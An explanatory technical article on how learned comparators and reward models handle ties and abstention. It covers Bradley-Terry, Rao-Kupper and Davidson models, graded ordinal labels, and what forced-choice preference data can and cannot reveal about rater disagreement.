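# Ternary and binary preference labels for learned comparators: when a comparator should declare a tie or abstain

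## Comparators, labels and the third outcome

A learned comparator is a trained model that takes two options and outputs which is better. The options are usually two chatbot answers to the same question, but they can also be two translations, two images or two clips of a robot walking. Developers use comparators to train other models, to grade them, and to choose among candidate answers. Most comparators learn from binary labels, which name one option as the winner. Ternary labels add a third value, "neither". Many real pairs have no evident winner, so anyone who builds a comparator has to deal with them somehow, even if only by ignoring the problem.

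### From preferences to a trained model

The standard way to train a language model on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes it in three phases. In the first, engineers fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples of the task. In the second, the fine-tuned model generates pairs of answers to many prompts, and labelers mark the answer they prefer in each pair. The engineers then fit a reward model to these labels. This is a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. In the third phase, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model, now called the policy, so that its answers earn high rewards. A penalty keeps the policy close to the fine-tuned model, because the reward model is only accurate on answers like the ones it learned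 from.

Labels can come from humans or AI systems, the two sources of reward that *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, adds programs that check whether a task has succeeded. A preference label from any of these sources is weaker evidence than the answer key to a mathematics test. Human labelers work under instructions and time pressure, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, and two reasonable labelers may disagree. Some reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong.

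Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues began from a known result: for any reward function, the policy that best trades reward against the penalty has a closed form. Turning that form around expresses the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same for the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so subtracting the rewards of two answers to the same prompt cancels it. Engineers can then minimize the resulting loss directly on the labeled pairs, without fitting a reward model first or running reinforcement learning afterwards. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) says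 this makes training simpler and more stable. A policy trained this way is also a comparator, with an implicit reward for each answer that depends on how much more probable the policy makes that answer than the starting model does.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Both routes need a rule that connects rewards to labels, and the usual choice is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, starts its account with a positive strength $p$ for each option, where A beats B with probability $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. Writing each strength as $e^r$, with $r$ the reward, gives

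$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad d = r_A - r_B$$

The difference $d$ is the reward gap. A gap of 0.2 gives A a 55% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The chance depends only on the gap, so adding ten to both rewards does not change it. A high reward therefore does not by itself mean that an answer is good.

Fitting the model means choosing rewards that make the observed labels as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is $-\log \sigma(d)$, where $d$ is now the winner's reward minus the loser's. The loss is 0.13 when the winner's reward is higher by 2, 0.60 when it is higher by 0.2, and 2.13 when it is lower by 2.

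This formula cannot represent a tie, because the two chances of winning, $\sigma(d)$ and $\sigma(-d)$, always add up to 1, as in the first example (55% and 45%) and the second (88% and 12%). Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, note that the stronger option always gets the higher chance unless the two strengths are exactly equal. When they are equal, the formula gives each option a 50% chance of winning, which is different from predicting a tie. Suppose that 100 raters with firm opinions split evenly over one pair, and that another 100 see no difference between the options in a second pair. Bradley-Terry describes both pairs with a gap of zero. If the raters faced a forced choice, where they had to name a winner even when they saw no difference, the two sets of labels could also look alike.

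*TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of this problem from a binary version of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. The prompt asks what activity Ninette de Valois pursued professionally. Both answers describe her as a dancer, a choreographer and the founder of the Royal Ballet, and GPT-4 gave both a score of 8.5, but the dataset lists one as the winner. Because $-\log \sigma(d)$ keeps falling as $d$ grows, training on this pair pushes the two rewards apart with no natural stopping point. Almost the only differences the model can learn from are the order of the facts and a line in the winning answer that reads "Confidence: 95%".

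### Label, output and decision

A third outcome can enter at three points, which are easy to confuse. Raters may have a button for it, which makes it part of the label. The comparator may output it, for instance by returning 40% for A, 25% for B and 35% for a tie. Or the person who uses the comparator may add a decision rule, such as acting on the verdict only when one side has at least a 70% chance of winning. Under Bradley-Terry, that means a score gap of about 0.85 or more. For smaller gaps, the rule might send the pair to a human or keep both answers.

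A developer can adopt any of these without the others. The 70% rule can be applied to a comparator trained without ties, though the comparator's probabilities may not be accurate enough to rely on. A developer can also let raters declare ties and then train a comparator that has no option to declare one.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an early and influential system of this last kind. It taught simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from human comparisons of clips one or two seconds long. While the policy acted, people compared clips of its behavior and the reward model was repeatedly refitted to their answers. Raters could choose left, right, "tie" or "can't tell". The instructions told them to click "tie" if both clips looked about the same, and "can't tell" if they did not understand a clip or found it hard to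 evaluate. For a task in which a pendulum should point upward, raters were told to expect many ties where the pendulum had fallen over and many "can't tells" where it was off the side of the screen.

Christiano and colleagues stored a "tie" as a label split equally between the two clips, and they left "can't tell" pairs out of the database. Their reward model was a Bradley-Terry model with two outcomes, adjusted for a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Training on a tie could therefore bring the two clips' rewards closer together, but the trained comparator could not return a tie.

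A comparator abstains when it does not name a winner, for whatever reason. This differs from rewarding a chatbot for answering "I don't know", because there the non-answer is one of the options being compared.

### Four reasons for not naming a winner

Sometimes the options are equally good. A request for a prime number below ten, for example, has four correct answers, and a rater has no reason to prefer one over another. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, has a "Ties" subset of questions with several valid answers. Its scoring tests whether every correct answer gets a higher reward than every incorrect one, and whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is wider than the spread among the correct ones, which don't need identical rewards.

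In other pairs, one option is better by too little for the judge to notice. The statisticians Rao and Kupper, whom Chen and colleagues quote, wrote in 1967 of a "threshold of sensory perception" below which a judge declares a tie. Unlike exact equality, such ties are not transitive. If the threshold is 0.5, and A leads B by 0.4 and B leads C by 0.4, the judge declares both pairs tied but prefers A to C, because A leads C by 0.8.

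Lack of information is different again. The pendulum off the screen may or may not be upright, and a labeler who cannot follow either of two proofs cannot tell which is valid, though the proofs may differ greatly. A whole evaluation can also have too little information. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, works through a case in which people prefer one model to another 56% of the time. An evaluator would need about 731 judgments to have a 90% chance of detecting that difference, so an inconclusive result from 500 judgments would be poor evidence that the models are equally good.

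The last reason is incomparability, meaning that neither option is better and they are not equal either. One answer to a grieving person may be kinder and the other more candid, and a rater who cares about both may have no way to weigh kindness against candor. A small improvement to one answer helps distinguish incomparability from equality. If two answers are exactly equal, correcting a typo in one should make it the winner, but if they are incomparable, the rater still can't choose after the correction.

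| Reason | Would a sharper or better-informed judge name a winner? | Would a slight improvement to one option settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| True equality | No | Yes |
| Difference too small to perceive | Yes | Only if it lifts the gap above the threshold |
| Lack of information | Usually | No, if the judge still cannot evaluate the options |
| Incomparability | No | Usually not |

Henzgen and Hüllermeier (2023) make a related distinction in *Weighting by Tying*, which studies how to measure agreement between two rankings that may contain ties. They separate indifference, where the items are equal, from incomparability, where the true order is unknown. If two rankings both tie A with B out of indifference, they agree, and a measure of agreement should credit them for it. If both tie A with B because the order is unknown, the hidden orders might match or conflict, so the result should be a range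 of possible values. *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* (2017), which deals with a university admissions platform, makes the same distinction. It treats indifference as information and incomparability as a lack of information, so a statement of indifference constrains the outcome more.

Both works use "incomparability" to mean missing knowledge. In philosophy the word more often means a clash of values. It seems worth distinguishing the two in preference labels, because further study of the options can supply missing knowledge but will not resolve a clash of values.

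A single "tie" button records all four reasons as the same label. The 2017 interface did somewhat better because its second button captured much of the missing information. Many ties in more recent experiments on language models do not come from a rater. Chen and colleagues generated 32 translations of each sentence and treated the two non-identical translations with the closest scores on an automatic quality metric as tied. Guo and colleagues counted two answers as tied when their quality scores in UltraFeedback were identical. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) lists the lack of human-labeled ties as a limitation and attributes it to cost. Near-equal scores from a model could reflect any of the four reasons, so results from such data should be applied to human ties with some caution.

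### What developers do with a tied pair

A tied pair is a training pair whose members are of nearly equal quality; a clear pair has an evident winner. Developers usually treat a tied pair in one of four ways:

- drop it from the training set
- name a winner by coin flip
- give each side half a label
- model the tie as an outcome of its own

Dropping ties is common. Chen and colleagues cite the developers of Meta's Llama 3 models, who ran DPO only on pairs in which one answer was rated better or significantly better, and discarded pairs of similar answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that labels on very similar pairs tend to be noisy and expensive, which is a reason to drop them. But developers have often already paid for those labels, and a model that never trains on close pairs gets no direct evidence about where differences stop mattering. Dropping ties can also exaggerate differences.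 If A wins 42 comparisons, loses 28 and ties 30, its win rate is 60% without the ties and 57% if each tie counts as half a win. Lee, who discards ties in his main analysis, finds that they concentrate among closely matched models, and that other ways of encoding them shrink the measured margins without changing his overall conclusions.

The coin flip keeps the pair and picks its winner at random. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) uses a version in which each of two near-equivalent answers is equally likely to appear as the winner. Any single label is then arbitrary, but the errors cancel over many pairs. They may not cancel if the dataset's original labels are kept. If the dataset's builders habitually broke ties in favor of the longer answer, for example, the errors would all favor length and the model would learn that preference.

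Half a label for each side is what Christiano and colleagues used. The loss on the pair becomes

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-d)$$

which is lowest at $d=0$, where it equals 0.69. This is exactly the average loss of the coin flip, so the two methods aim at the same target, and the half label removes the luck of the draw. It suits true equality well. It suits ignorance badly, because a rater who cannot evaluate two proofs has given no reason to pull their rewards together, and Christiano and colleagues were right to leave such pairs out.

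It is less clear whether half labels work better than dropping ties. *RENEW* (2026), a method for training networks that predict how an environment will respond to actions, drops tied pairs by default on the grounds that their training signal is uninformative. Christiano and colleagues had argued the opposite, that ties carry significant information as long as they are not too common. The experiments in *RENEW* do not settle the question. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, including ties as half labels cut the prediction error of a baseline method from 0.115 to 0.086 but raised that of *RENEW* from 0.078 to 0.085. Both changes are weak evidence, because there were only five runs each and the error bars overlap. The ties were also of the cleanest kind, with exactly the same error for both predictions.

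The fourth treatment replaces Bradley-Terry with a model that assigns probabilities to three outcomes. The usual choices are the Rao-Kupper model and Davidson's 1970 alternative. *Reward Lightning* (2026) trains a reward model for video generation this way. The stated reason is that plain Bradley-Terry often gives tied pairs sizeable reward gaps and so confuses them with decisive wins, whereas the three-outcome loss clusters their gaps near zero. Half labels also pull gaps toward zero, but they cannot distinguish raters who split evenly from raters who all see a tie, and they leave the comparator with only two outcomes to predict.

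## Probability models that leave room for a tie

The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models each extend Bradley-Terry with one parameter that controls how common ties are. Rao and Kupper based their model on the limits of a judge's perception, while Davidson started from a rule about the odds of winning and losing.

### Rao-Kupper: a threshold of perception

Suppose that on each judgment a judge perceives the reward gap $d$ as $d+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise. If the noise follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one), the perceived gap is positive with probability $\sigma(d)$. A judge who names A when the perceived gap is positive and B when it is negative therefore behaves exactly as Bradley-Terry predicts.

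Rao and Kupper's judge needs more than a positive difference. The judge names A only if the perceived difference is above a tie threshold $\alpha$, names B only if it is below $-\alpha$, and declares a tie in between. Moving the cut-off from 0 to $\alpha$ turns $\sigma(d)$ into $\sigma(d-\alpha)$, and the same step for B gives

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(d-\alpha), \qquad P(B \text{ wins}) = \sigma(-d-\alpha)$$

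The rest is the probability of a tie, which works out as

$$P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\alpha}-1)\,\sigma(d-\alpha)\,\sigma(-d-\alpha)$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives Bradley-Terry again. Many papers report $\nu = e^\alpha$ in place of $\alpha$ itself.

When $\nu=3$, $\alpha$ is about 1.10, and two equal options each win 25% of the time and tie 50% of the time. If A is better by 2, A wins 71% of the time, B wins 4%, and 25% of judgments are ties. Ties still occur at gaps well above $\alpha$ because noise sometimes reduces the perceived difference to below the threshold.

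### Davidson: fixed odds of winning and losing

In Agresti's (1992) form of Bradley-Terry, the logarithm of P(A wins)/P(B wins) equals the difference between the two strengths. Davidson wanted to keep this property when ties are possible. The property follows from the psychologist Duncan Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds between two options do not depend on what other options are available. If the odds of A beating B are 7 to 1 without a tie button, they should still be 7 to 1 with one. Rao-Kupper breaks the axiom. At a strength difference of $d=2$, the odds should be $e^2$, or 7.4 to 1, but the model gives A a 71% chance of winning and B a 4% chance, or odds of about 16 to 1.

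The axiom does not say how common ties are, so Davidson needed a second assumption. As Chen and colleagues recount, he required the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, which is the square root of their product. In their notation,

$$P(\text{tie}) = 2\nu\sqrt{P(A \text{ wins})\,P(B \text{ wins})}$$

Now call B's chance of winning $q$. By the axiom A's chance is $e^d q$, and by the second assumption the chance of a tie is $2\nu e^{d/2}q$. The three have to add up to 1, which fixes $q$ and gives

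$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}+2\nu e^{-d/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 2\nu e^{-d/2}\,P(A \text{ wins})$$

With $\nu=0$ this is Bradley-Terry. Papers scale $\nu$ differently, so a value copied from one to another may need converting. *Paired comparisons with ties*, a note on statistical measurement, leaves out the factor of 2, so $\nu=1$ in Chen and colleagues' formula corresponds to $\nu=2$ in the note.

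At $\nu=1$ the formula simplifies to $P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(d/2)^2$. A judge would produce this probability by making two independent Bradley-Terry judgments, each with half the real gap, and naming a winner only when both agreed.

### How the predictions differ

The table uses $\nu=3$ for Rao-Kupper and $\nu=1$ for Davidson, so equal options tie half the time under both. Each cell gives the chance that A wins, that the pair ties, and that B wins. Some rows do not add up to 100 because of rounding.

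| Reward gap $d$ | Bradley-Terry (A / B) | Rao-Kupper (A / tie / B) | Davidson (A / tie / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 / 50% | 25 / 50 / 25% | 25 / 50 / 25% |
| 1 | 73 / 27% | 48 / 42 / 11% | 39 / 47 / 14% |
| 2 | 88 / 12% | 71 / 25 / 4% | 53 / 39 / 7% |
| 4 | 98 / 2% | 95 / 5 / 1% | 78 / 21 / 1% |

As the gap grows, the chance of a tie falls much more slowly under Davidson than under Rao-Kupper. Once the gap is large, each further unit multiplies that chance by about 0.61 under Davidson and about 0.37 under Rao-Kupper.

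The models also differ in which votes they predict a tie button will turn into ties. In a forced choice at $d=2$, A would get 88 of 100 votes and B would get 12. Under Davidson, adding the button turns 39% of each option's votes into ties. Under Rao-Kupper, A loses about a fifth of its votes and B loses almost two-thirds, because most votes for the weaker option came from judges whom noise had only just tipped the wrong way. A developer could test this by showing the same pairs to two groups of raters, one with a tie button and one without, and comparing the groups' ratios of wins to losses. Rao-Kupper's prediction seems more plausible for careful raters, who presumably press "tie" more often when they are about to make a mistake.

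Rao-Kupper fits worse when raters declare ties for other reasons. Both models make ties most likely at $d=0$ and less likely as the gap grows, so they treat a tie from a rater who could not follow two proofs as evidence that the proofs are about equally good. Such a tie pulls the rewards together more strongly under Rao-Kupper. If the current rewards differ by 4, one tie adds 3.1 to the Rao-Kupper loss and 1.6 to the Davidson loss. Davidson's model is therefore the safer choice when developers do not know why their raters declare ties, although it does not model ignorance or incomparability either.

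### Setting the tie parameter

The simplest approach is to fix the parameter in advance. Chen and colleagues assumed that equal options tie half the time, which gives the values 3 and 1 in the table. For a different tie rate $t$ between equal options, the formulas are $\nu=(1+t)/(1-t)$ for Rao-Kupper and $\nu=t/(1-t)$ for Davidson. If equal options tie 20% of the time, for example, the values are 1.5 and 0.25. However, $t$ is hard to estimate because nobody observes which pairs are exactly equal. The share of ties in the whole dataset is a poor estimate, because most pairs aren't equal and so tie less often.

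The meaning of a fixed threshold $\alpha$ also depends on the scale of the rewards. In DPO, the implicit reward gap is $\beta$ times a difference in log probabilities, so changing $\beta$ without adjusting $\alpha$ changes what counts as a tie. With $\alpha=1.10$ and $\beta=1$, a gap equal to the threshold means that training has tripled the probability of one answer relative to the other. With $\beta=0.1$, it means that training has multiplied this relative probability by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000.

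The second approach is to train a comparator on the clear pairs and tune the threshold afterwards. Venuto, Hocking and colleagues (2014), in *Support vector comparison machines*, describe this for a ranking method called SVMrank. After training, the developer tries a range of thresholds and keeps the one that mislabels the fewest training pairs, including the tied ones. They point out that the tied pairs contribute nothing to the ranking function, and that a threshold chosen in a separate step may not be the best one.

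Their alternative learns from tied and clear pairs at once. It fixes the threshold at 1 and adjusts the ranking function so that tied pairs differ by less than 1 and clear pairs by more than 1, with as wide a margin as possible on both sides. Fixing the threshold doesn't restrict the model, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving the threshold. Venuto and colleagues report that this method beat SVMrank on simulated data and on a dataset of sushi preferences when the data included tied pairs.

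A probability model makes the third approach, estimation, straightforward. The threshold $\alpha$ becomes one more parameter, which training fits together with the rewards to maximize the probability of the observed wins, losses and ties. The data must contain ties, because without them lowering $\alpha$ raises the probability of every label and the estimate goes to zero.

### When one threshold serves everyone

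Raters differ in how readily they declare a tie, so using a single threshold for all of them causes errors in the estimated rewards. Suppose one rater has a threshold of 0.2 and another has a threshold of 3. The first declares a tie on 10% of equal pairs and the second on 91%. The average is about 50%, so a shared threshold of 1.10 appears to fit.

If a pair has a true gap of 2 and only the quick rater labels it, many times over, a Rao-Kupper model with the shared threshold estimates the gap at 2.80. If only the cautious rater labels it, the estimate is 0.60. A reward model trained on both raters' labels would then learn large differences between answers on the quick rater's prompts and small ones on the cautious rater's, even if the true gaps were the same.

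The threshold for calling a tie can also vary with the prompt. People may choose between two arithmetic answers because of one wrong digit, yet call two poems of quite different quality a tie. One fix is to estimate a separate threshold for each rater or kind of prompt, but this requires enough labels from each and overlap in which prompts the raters label. If one rater labels all the coding prompts and nothing else, it is impossible to tell from the data whether the rater is cautious or the coding answers really are close.

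Mixing raters also makes it harder to tell the Davidson and Rao-Kupper models apart. If the quick and the cautious rater each judge half the pairs with a gap of 2, their pooled labels are 56% wins, 38% ties and 5% losses. That is much closer to Davidson's 53/39/7 than to Rao-Kupper's 71/25/4, even though both raters follow Rao-Kupper exactly. So a better fit of Davidson's model to pooled data does not show that individual raters obey the choice axiom.

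### Graded labels

Some datasets ask raters how much better the winner is, for instance "slightly better" or "significantly better". The threshold idea extends to this directly. With seven levels from −3 to +3, six thresholds cut the line of perceived differences into seven intervals, and the interval around zero is the tie. Statisticians call this ordinal regression, a method for predicting categories that have an order. If the thresholds are $\zeta_{-3} < \zeta_{-2} < \zeta_{-1} < \zeta_1 < \zeta_2 < \zeta_3$, then

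$$P(\text{tie}) = \sigma(\zeta_1 - d) - \sigma(\zeta_{-1} - d)$$

and each other level has the same form, with its own two thresholds. With only $\zeta_1=\alpha$ and $\zeta_{-1}=-\alpha$, this is Rao-Kupper.

Suppose the thresholds lie at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, and A is better by 1. About 12% of raters would call A significantly better, 26% better and 24% slightly better. About 20% would declare a tie, and the remaining 18% would prefer B to some degree.

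Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, used this model to train reward models for language models. They present it as the first principled framework for the purpose. The statistics are older: *Bradley-Terry-Luce models with an ordered response* (1986) had already extended Bradley-Terry to graded answers, with ties as a special case. Afsharrad and colleagues compared the model with three methods that developers had used to fit graded labels into the Bradley-Terry loss:

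- The margin method, from Meta's Llama 2, subtracts a number from the reward gap before computing the loss, such as 3 for "significantly better" and 1 for "slightly better".
- The scaled method multiplies the loss by such a number, so that strong preferences count for more.
- The soft-label method treats a grade as a win probability, for instance 95% for the strongest preference and 65% for the weakest.

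In all three methods, a developer picks the numbers by hand. With a single constant margin, the margin method's loss is exactly the Rao-Kupper loss for a win, so the method is closer to a proper model than it looks, but it has no matching term for a tie.

Afsharrad and colleagues learned the thresholds together with the rewards. If the model already places every training pair in the correct interval, doubling all rewards and thresholds lowers the loss further, so both can grow without limit. They added a penalty on large thresholds to prevent this. They also tried a symmetric version, in which "slightly better" for A and for B have mirror-image thresholds, and an asymmetric version, in which all six thresholds can vary independently.

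The experiments used three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and two datasets with seven-level human labels, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, measured how often each reward model scored the better answer higher, giving twelve average scores in total. The symmetric version was best in seven of them, one of the older methods in four, and a different ordinal loss in one. Two of the seven wins were by 0.3 percentage points or less, and every run used the same random seed. This is moderate evidence that learned thresholds help, weaker than the paper's description of consistent superiority suggests.

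The model did better at predicting the grades themselves. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, it predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted thresholds to reward models already trained with the older methods, and the best of these got the exact level 16.1% of the time and came within one level 48.7% of the time. The result supports Venuto and colleagues' argument for learning the threshold and the ranking together. However, the comparison was a little unfair because the thresholds added after training were fitted to the same pairs that had trained the reward models. Reward gaps tend to be too large on training pairs, so thresholds fitted to held-out pairs might have done better.

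On RewardBench, the model made 282 errors, compared with 433 for plain Bradley-Terry training, and the average reward gap on the wrong pairs fell from 3.83 to 0.50. The drop in errors is more convincing than the drop in the gap, because the penalty on thresholds keeps rewards small on right and wrong pairs alike, so part of the smaller gap may only be a change of scale.

Afsharrad and colleagues moved training labels by one level to imitate annotators who consistently misjudge the strength of a preference. The RewardBench average was 84.6% with every label moved and 84.3% with clean labels. Each label was equally likely to move up or down, so the errors mostly cancelled out. The experiment did not test annotators with a wide tie threshold, who would move labels toward zero every time. The paper also defines the zero level to cover two different cases, answers that are about equal and raters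 who are unsure.

A model can also rate each answer separately on an ordered scale. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a reward model to output a probability for each of several ratings, and computes the chance that one answer's rating is higher than the other's. The probability of a tie is the chance that the two ratings are the same, so no threshold is needed. If each of two answers is equally likely to be rated 7 or 8, they tie half the time.

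### Fitting Bradley-Terry to raters who see ties

Most preference datasets come from forced choices, including pairs that raters would have called ties. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* works out what this does to the rewards. It assumes that raters follow Rao-Kupper, and that a rater who sees a tie but must name a winner picks one at random. A's share of the labels is then its chance of winning plus half the chance of a tie. Bradley-Terry fitted to these labels finds the gap

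$$\hat d = d + \log\frac{2\nu + (1+\nu^2)e^{-d}}{1+\nu^2+2\nu e^{-d}}$$

The second term always has the opposite sign to $d$, so the estimated gap is too small. The error is at most $\log\frac{1+\nu^2}{2\nu}$, which is 0.51 for $\nu=3$ and 1.62 for $\nu=10$. With $\nu=3$ and a true gap of 2, A gets 83% of the labels and the estimated gap is 1.61. The proportional error is largest for small gaps, which are underestimated by about a quarter when $\nu=3$.

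Small reward gaps are common. The paper cites a study that trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations with an assistant. For 83.6% of the pairs, the average reward gap between the chosen and the rejected answer was between −0.6 and 2.94. In one pair with almost no gap, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. The chosen answer asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the rejected one asks what kind of program the user is looking for.

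The result depends heavily on the assumption that raters pick at random. In Rao and Kupper's account, a judge who declares a tie has perceived a difference, but one too small to state a preference. If the judge follows that slight leaning when forced to choose, the labels fit Bradley-Terry exactly and there is no bias. The table shows the gap that Bradley-Terry would recover in different cases when the true gap is 2, again with $\nu=3$ for Rao-Kupper and $\nu=1$ for Davidson.

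| Treatment of ties | Ties follow Rao-Kupper | Ties follow Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Raters must choose and follow their leaning | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Raters must choose and pick at random | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| The developer drops the ties | 2.80 | 2.00 |

Under Davidson's model, dropping ties doesn't distort the estimated gap, because the odds of winning and losing are correct without them. Breaking ties at random halves every gap when $\nu=1$, but that may not matter much, since halving all rewards only changes their scale. Under Rao-Kupper, breaking ties at random shrinks gaps unevenly. If A leads B by 2 and B leads C by 2, each of those gaps shrinks to 1.61, but the gap of 4 between A and C shrinks to 3.51, more than the 3.22 that the two smaller gaps add up to. No set of rewards can match all three gaps. The theorem is therefore exact only when each prompt has two answers, and with more answers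 the fitted rewards would be a compromise.

The bias doesn't change which option has the higher reward, but it matters when someone uses the size of the gap, for example to abstain on close pairs. If a comparator with this bias named a winner only when it was at least 70% confident, it would abstain until the true gap reached about 1.10, instead of the intended 0.85.

The paper's experiments give only limited evidence that the effect is large. In a simulation with known rewards, the gaps from a network trained with Bradley-Terry were only 0.02 to 0.04 further from the truth than those from a network trained with Rao-Kupper. The paper also proposes a correction that subtracts the estimated bias during training. On HH-RLHF, with a very small language model, the correction raised test accuracy from 53.3% to 60.4% with $\nu=5$, the best of three values tried. The reason for this gain is unclear.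 Accuracy depends only on the sign of the gap, which the bias does not change, so the gain probably comes from some other effect of the correction on training.

The paper had no human-labeled ties, so its data could not show how raters behave when they see a tie and have to choose. A simple check would be to ask raters for a choice even after they press "tie", then count how often that choice matches the majority of other raters. A match rate near 50% on pairs where the others have a clear preference would support the assumption that raters pick at random. A rate well above 50% would mean that forced choices carry information that a tie label discards.

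## What a forced choice hides: the information in binary and ternary labels

Suppose that many raters label one pair under forced choice and their votes split evenly between A and B. At least three different situations could produce this result:

- **Noise:** every rater could go either way, and might answer differently tomorrow.
- **A lasting split:** half the raters firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B.
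- **Hidden ties:** no rater sees a difference, and each one picks at random because the interface demands a winner.

When raters disagree on a forced choice, the right response depends on whether the cause is noise, a lasting split in their preferences, or ties that the forced choice hid. More labels will average out noise. A lasting split may be a reason to give different users different answers, and hidden ties may be a reason to ask raters for more detail or to name no winner. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that forced choices from anonymous raters cannot distinguish the three causes, however many labels a developer collects.

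### Why the votes are ambiguous

In the model behind this proof, each rater has some probability of preferring A, some probability of preferring B, and some probability of answering "neither", which covers ties, refusals and incomparability. A rater's lean is the probability of preferring A minus the probability of preferring B. Three numbers then describe the raters' views of a pair:

- $\mu$, the average lean, from −1 (everyone prefers B) to 1 (everyone prefers A)
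- $\tau$, the variance of the lean from one rater to another, which measures lasting disagreement
- $u$, the average probability of "neither"

Under forced choice, a rater who would have answered "neither" flips a fair coin. The share of labels for A is then

$$P(\text{label A}) = \frac{1+\mu}{2}$$

Neither $\tau$ nor $u$ appears in this formula, so the labels determine only the average lean. An even vote means $\mu=0$, but $(\tau, u)$ could then be (0, 0) for pure noise, (1, 0) for a complete split, or (0, 1) if everyone sees a tie.

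The vote does put some limits on the other two numbers. A rater who answers "neither" 60% of the time can have a lean of at most 0.4, and the same reasoning for the whole group gives

$$u \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1-u-\mu^2$$

Saravanan and colleagues showed that every combination within these limits is possible. If A gets 70% of the votes, for example, $\mu$ is 0.4. This could mean that every rater prefers A 70% of the time, that 70% of raters always prefer A and the rest always prefer B, or that 40% always prefer A and the other 60% see a tie. The limits allow only one possibility when the vote is unanimous, and more than one otherwise.

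A better reward model would not solve this problem. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that, even when the data don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, Bradley-Terry training finds the rewards whose predicted win rates come closest to those in the data, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. At best, the model learns that A wins 70% of the time, and all three explanations above fit that number equally well.

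### A tie button and repeated questions

A developer can learn more by letting raters answer "neither", or by asking the same rater about the same pair twice. Here is what each method would show if the original vote was even:

| Situation | Forced choice | With a tie button | Same rater, two forced choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50, no ties | Answers match half the time |
| Lasting split | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50, no ties | Answers always match |
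| Hidden ties | 50 / 50 | All ties | Answers match half the time |

The developer needs both a tie button and repeated questions to distinguish ties, noise and lasting splits. The tie button reveals $u$ directly but does not separate noise from a lasting split. Repeating questions reveals $\tau$, but without a tie button, hidden ties cannot be separated from noise.

The calculation for repeated questions is simple. Let $D_{\text{diff}}$ be how often two different raters disagree, and $D_{\text{same}}$ how often one rater gives two different answers. Then

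$$\tau = 2\,(D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}})$$

With a 70/30 vote, two different raters disagree 42% of the time. If raters contradict themselves 30% of the time, $\tau$ is 0.24. These figures fit a group in which 40% always prefer A and 60% see a tie, but also one in which the 60% never see a tie and change their minds at random.

This method assumes that a rater's two answers are independent apart from the rater's stable views. A rater who remembers the first answer may just repeat it, which would make noise look like lasting disagreement among raters, so it seems sensible to leave a long interval between the two questions and swap the order of the options.

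Estimating these numbers separately for every pair takes a lot of labels. Saravanan and colleagues give sample sizes that guarantee a correct choice among the three responses. For one pair with the values in their simulation and a 95% guarantee, the formulas give about 36,000 forced choices, 9,000 repeated questions and 570 labels with a tie button. These bounds are very cautious, but even a small fraction of them far exceeds the handful of labels per pair in most datasets. The formula for $\tau$ also holds for averages over a dataset, which a developer could estimate by pooling thousands of pairs with only a few labels on each.

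The paper's experiments use only synthetic data, generated from the model that the proofs assume. One experiment simulated 360 pairs, with each of three responses correct for a third of them. Forced choices alone gave the right response a third of the time, which is no better than chance. Adding only a tie button or only repeated questions left two of the three responses confused with each other, while adding both made all three reliably distinguishable. The simulations confirm the mathematics but don't show how common each situation is among real raters.

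### Ties that raters do not break at random

The most favorable assumption for forced choice is that raters break ties with a fair coin. Suppose instead that raters who see a tie tend to pick the longer answer. If the longer answer gets 80% of the votes, all of those votes may come from raters who saw a tie and chose by length, while the other 20% of raters prefer the shorter answer. The majority vote then favors an answer that no rater preferred. A developer who does not know how raters break ties may not even be able to tell from the labels which answer raters prefer on average. Showing the answers in random order protects against a tendency to pick the first one, but not against a tendency to pick the longer one.

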